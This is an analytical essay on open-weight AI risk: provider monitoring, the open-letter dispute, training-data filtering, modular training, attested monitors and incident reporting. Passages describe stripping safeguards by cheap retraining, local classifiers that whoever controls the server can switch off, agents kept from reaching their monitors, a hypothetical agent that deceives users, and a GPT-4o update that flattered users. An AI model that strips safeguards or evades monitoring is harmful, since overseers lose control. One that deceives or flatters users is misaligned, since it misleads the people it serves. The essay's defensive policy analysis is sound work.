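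1. Containment: people can get the dangerous capability only through the service.
2. Visibility: the provider can see how customers use it.
3. Recognition: the provider can tell harmful use from legitimate use.
4. Cut-off: the provider can stop a harmful user.

If all four premises hold, the provider can catch many attackers early and limit the damage. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an online essay, emphasises the last one. A company that stores its own weights can block anyone who breaks its terms, whereas anybody can download an open model anonymously.

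| Way of running the model | What it removes | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with zero data retention | Some recognition, because patterns across requests are harder to find | Check each request, close the account |
| Private cloud run by another company | Some visibility, if that company does the monitoring | Withdraw the model |
| Enclave | Visibility and recognition, unless detection software runs inside | Turn off the service |
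| Licensed weights with a connection | Visibility, recognition and, if someone steals the weights, containment | Stop the model remotely |
| Licensed weights behind an air gap | The same, plus cut-off | Withhold updates, go to court |
| Open weights | All four | Nothing about existing copies |

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can download them. If a hospital switches from a hosted model to Kimi K2.6, the hosted model's provider can no longer observe how that hospital uses AI. But the switch doesn't make Kimi any easier for a criminal to get, because Moonshot had already published it. Nearly all of the added misuse risk therefore comes from publishing the weights rather than from an honest organisation's decision to run them.

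Containment is also temporary. By November 2026 anyone could download an open model comparable to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted organisations in June. Monitoring can therefore only delay misuse of a new capability by a few months, during which defenders can repair their systems.

Safeguards can be removed from hosted models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes research that removed them from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model, with a small amount of retraining that cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. The paper concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness. That is true, but a provider that sells retraining can inspect the training data and close the account, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

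### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Reports in July 2026 said that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, urged policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Microsoft's later copy also lists Google, OpenAI and Amazon, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

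The signatories argue that organisations want to control their own data and avoid depending on one provider, and that open weights let them run a model wherever they need it. They also argue that defenders need models about as strong as the ones attackers use. They accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think openness may make AI safer overall, because more people can look for flaws, and they want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms".

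Dario Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones, since it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He worries more that authoritarian governments will build the strongest models, and he recommends controls on chips and large-scale distillation to address that risk.

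Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software for open models. The Next Web notes that Anthropic is the only company in the dispute with a direct commercial injury, because Moonshot is accused of distilling Fable, but adds that this doesn't make Anthropic's safety case wrong.

Amodei and the signatories agree that nobody can recall published weights, and neither side wants a ban. They mainly disagree about what to do before the evidence is clear. Amodei is right that testing has to come before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a company can recall its product, but with open weights, the harm could be the first clear evidence, and by then thousands of people would have copies.

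They also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories have a good case in cybersecurity. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate its break-in after hosted ones refused, and a software company can often send out a fix within days. Amodei's counterexample is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to build. A security team's need to read its own logs does not justify publishing a model with advanced knowledge of dangerous viruses.

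The weak point of Amodei's proposal is enforcement, because American tests alone would not cover the Chinese models. He accepts that testing would have to be global, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons because they threaten China too.

Researchers outside these companies are divided as well. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) stress that people can modify open models at will, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly, but they still want a mix of open and closed development. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper, says his group uses open models for safety research and he thinks they help to share power, but he sees no way to keep them from bad actors.

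*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. This figure is one writer's guess, and most of it comes from a small chance of a catastrophe. The post also argues that open models could reduce even larger risks from later systems by speeding up safety research.

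Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, is less worried. According to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he thinks critics wrongly treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed and forget that a downloaded model is of little use without computing power and tools. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, agree that the largest models are hard for amateurs to run and retrain. But they add that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified model with people who couldn't have done it themselves.

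### Who needs the strongest weights

The signatories are right that many organisations need control over their data. But enclaves, licensed weights or somewhat weaker open models might meet that need, so it doesn't follow that developers should publish their strongest weights.

Two alternatives would work for most hospitals. A hospital that is allowed to use an outside contractor could use an enclave, and one whose agreements forbid that could run an older open model for narrow tasks. The hospital in Sapporo deployed a model about ten months behind the best closed models.

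Courts and law firms are in a similar position. A law firm can use an enclave for a client's file if the client agrees. If a statute bars outsiders from seeing a file, the court needs to run a model on its own machines, but that can be a licensed or older model.

Intelligence agencies often can't rely on an enclave in someone else's data centre. US agencies already have closed models on classified networks, so licensed weights meet their need for secrecy. Open weights would also free them from a supplier's limits on use, but the dispute over those limits is about control rather than secrecy.

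Security teams are the hardest group to satisfy. A licensed copy or a model in an enclave may still refuse to read malicious code, and open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in most other work. An incident responder who can't share evidence but needs the newest capabilities may therefore find all three options inadequate.

Developers could help defenders they have vetted by licensing them a version that refuses fewer requests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might eventually go only to verified users. A small company in a country that American suppliers don't serve would still be left out, but it could use an open model a few months old, as Hugging Face did with good results. The company would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with the newest closed model, but publishing that model would also give it to every attacker who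 doesn't yet have it.

These needs justify a steady supply of good open models, including some that don't refuse security work, but not publishing every new model as soon as it is ready. Competition and lower prices may be further reasons to publish, but they have to be weighed against the risk separately.

### What could replace the provider's monitoring

The table gives a rough assessment of seven substitutes.

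| Measure | Careless user | Malicious user | Misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Finds faults that ordinary use triggers | Useful only if a bad result stops publication | Finds behaviour that shows up in tests |
| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training | The model can't volunteer it | Strong for specialised science, weak if the user supplies the knowledge | Little help, since ordinary skills can do damage |
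| Modular training | Much the same | Promising, but only in small models so far | Little help |
| Safeguards that resist retraining | Help, and may survive accidental damage | A short delay | Little help |
| Monitoring by the customer | Good | Good against one employee, useless if the customer is the attacker | Good, if the agent can't reach the monitor |
| Duties to log and report | Encourage care | Criminals ignore them | Help to find the cause afterwards |
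| Attested monitors | Good | Useful for licensed weights, useless for open ones | Good, if someone acts on the alerts |

For an honest hospital running a local model, the main risks are careless staff and misbehaving AI agents, and the hospital can do much of the monitoring that a provider would otherwise do. Stopping malicious users depends mainly on what developers do before they publish a model.

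#### Before the weights are published

A developer may decide from test results not to release a model. Before testing an open model, the tester should retrain it to stop refusing requests, because somebody else will do so after release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company did this with its Inkling models and also gave four outside organisations early access. The retrained versions were no more capable in dangerous fields than open models that people could already download, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

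If every developer measures its model only against what is already public, each can add a little risk and still pass, even though the comparison is sensible for a single model. Tse and colleagues warn that these increases can add up, and recommend stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones.

Until recently, few developers reported tests like these. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found tests of harmful retraining for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. None described a staged release. Z.ai has since staged the release of GLM-5.3, giving access to vetted security partners first, then offering wider access, and publishing the weights last. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that a model's openness depend on whether its safeguards meet risk standards.

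A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filters that remove documents related to biological threats from the training data. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, report that filtered models resisted thousands of steps of harmful retraining, and that one filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

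Filtering dangerous information out of training data does not stop a model from using such information when somebody supplies it in a document. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss proved ineffective, so success depends on how the filtering is done. It is unclear whether filtering can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A strict filter also removes harmless documents, which could make the model less useful to a hospital's virology laboratory.

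Modular training might avoid that last problem. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a method that AE Studio developed with Anthropic:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small block of extra neurons to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general part and the virology block together, but the training mostly changes the virology block.
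3. On general text, the developer occasionally switches on a random block, so that the model works well with or without it.
4. After training, the developer can delete a block to remove most of what the model learned about that subject.

The team tried this on an 800-million-parameter model with blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. One training run produced about the same results as five separate models trained on filtered data. Malicious retraining recovered little of the deleted knowledge, but it undid nearly all the effect of a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. When half the training data had no subject labels, the blocks isolated knowledge better than filtering did, which matters because nobody can label the whole web accurately.

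The method is still early research. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. The team measured how well models predicted text on a subject, which is only a rough guide to whether they could help someone do harm. The team also hasn't worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, and Anthropic doesn't use the method in its products. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as Kimi K2.6 does.

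If the method works at full size, a developer could publish the general part of a model and license the virology block to a hospital laboratory. The laboratory would have to guard the block, because anyone with a leaked copy could add it to the published model.

Safeguards designed to resist retraining have a poorer record. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that a new safeguard withstands thousands of steps of harmful retraining, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of protections for open models as a key gap in the evidence.

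Retraining can also damage safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on common, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A hospital that trains a local model on its own notes should then check that the model still refuses the requests it ought to.

#### On the customer's machines

A customer can see what a hosted provider normally can't, such as which internal files an agent opened and whether an employee had a reason to ask a question. The customer can also run published safety classifiers locally, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian. Anyone who controls the server can switch these classifiers off, so they mainly catch mistakes and unsophisticated misuse. A program that monitors an agent should run under an account the agent can't change, preferably on another machine.

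Organisations that try to monitor their own models will find little guidance. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports that participants lacked trusted standards and were still asking how to monitor an air-gapped system. Like the works council in Bonn, they also worried that monitoring could invade users' privacy. A hospital can limit the intrusion by monitoring only what an agent's tools do, which reveals less about the person using the agent.

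Legal duties could make more organisations keep useful logs. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act calls for providers of the riskiest open models to track and report serious incidents, according to Tse and colleagues. But a developer can't report incidents it doesn't know about. A hospital that runs a model unchanged does not become its provider under these rules, although someone who changes the model significantly can. A reporting duty would be more useful if it also applied to the organisation that holds the logs.

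An attested monitor would build oversight into the hardware. A key server would unlock the model only on a machine that proves it is running an approved monitor. The monitor would read prompts inside an enclave and send out only alerts or, on an air-gapped machine, store them for an inspector. Part of the technology exists, since Google uses attestation to protect Gemini on customers' servers.

Such a monitor can work only if people can't get the weights any other way, which rules out open models. A dishonest customer could also attack the hardware. Casper and colleagues doubt that tying models to particular hardware will be useful beyond a few special cases, and Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated it with a frontier model. The approach seems best suited to a bank or government laboratory that the developer already trusts with licensed weights.

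### Misbehaviour that developers never hear about

Providers also learn about their models' faults from ordinary use. Models don't always behave as they did in testing, and Rao and colleagues explain that developers use evidence from real use to fix systems, build new ones and improve later tests. In April 2025, for example, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open model gpt-oss-120b in this way, which had more than three million downloads a month.

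Rare faults are the easiest to miss. Suppose an agent deceives its user once in every million tasks. A provider that handles 100 million tasks a day would have about 100 cases a day to find and study. A hospital that handles 1,000 tasks a day would have about one case every three years, and would probably dismiss it as a glitch. If 5,000 such hospitals ran the same model, there would be about five cases a day among them, but nobody would notice the pattern unless the hospitals shared their incident reports. Without those reports, the developer might train its next model with the same fault.

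Providers may be unable to observe closed models too. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had no direct evidence of how the model behaved in a war.

Open weights partly make up for the provider's inability to observe a model, because outside researchers can examine the exact model that misbehaved. Thinking Machines says researchers learned how shallow many refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. But researchers can't investigate a fault in a hospital's system if the hospital never reports it.

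A customer could report most faults without revealing confidential text. A useful report would contain:

- the exact model and version, and any compression or retraining
- the tools the model could use and the general kind of task
- what it did wrong, and in how many tasks out of how many
- an invented example that produces the same behaviour

The Bonn hospital set a partial example by publishing its error counts, which other hospitals and the model's developer can learn from without seeing any patient's report.

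It is often unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour. Participants in the CAISI workshops didn't know where to report such behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Some developers have a channel for security researchers. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, explains how to report a vulnerability and when the company will treat the research as authorised. Developers could add a similar channel for users to report bad behaviour, such as a hospital whose model keeps inventing findings. However, Casper and colleagues warn that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety testers from legal action.

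Confidentiality makes it difficult to report a fault, even carefully. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs can contain personal data that an organisation may not share without consent, and that times and details can identify an unnamed user. Hospitals could send reports through an association that combines them before passing them on. An intelligence agency might need cleared staff at a body such as CAISI to reproduce the fault and describe it in unclassified terms.

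Customers' reports would still omit faults that nobody notices and anything a malicious user does. They would also be uneven, because an organisation with good monitoring will report more faults than one that never checks. Developers would therefore also need reports from organisations that looked carefully and found nothing wrong.
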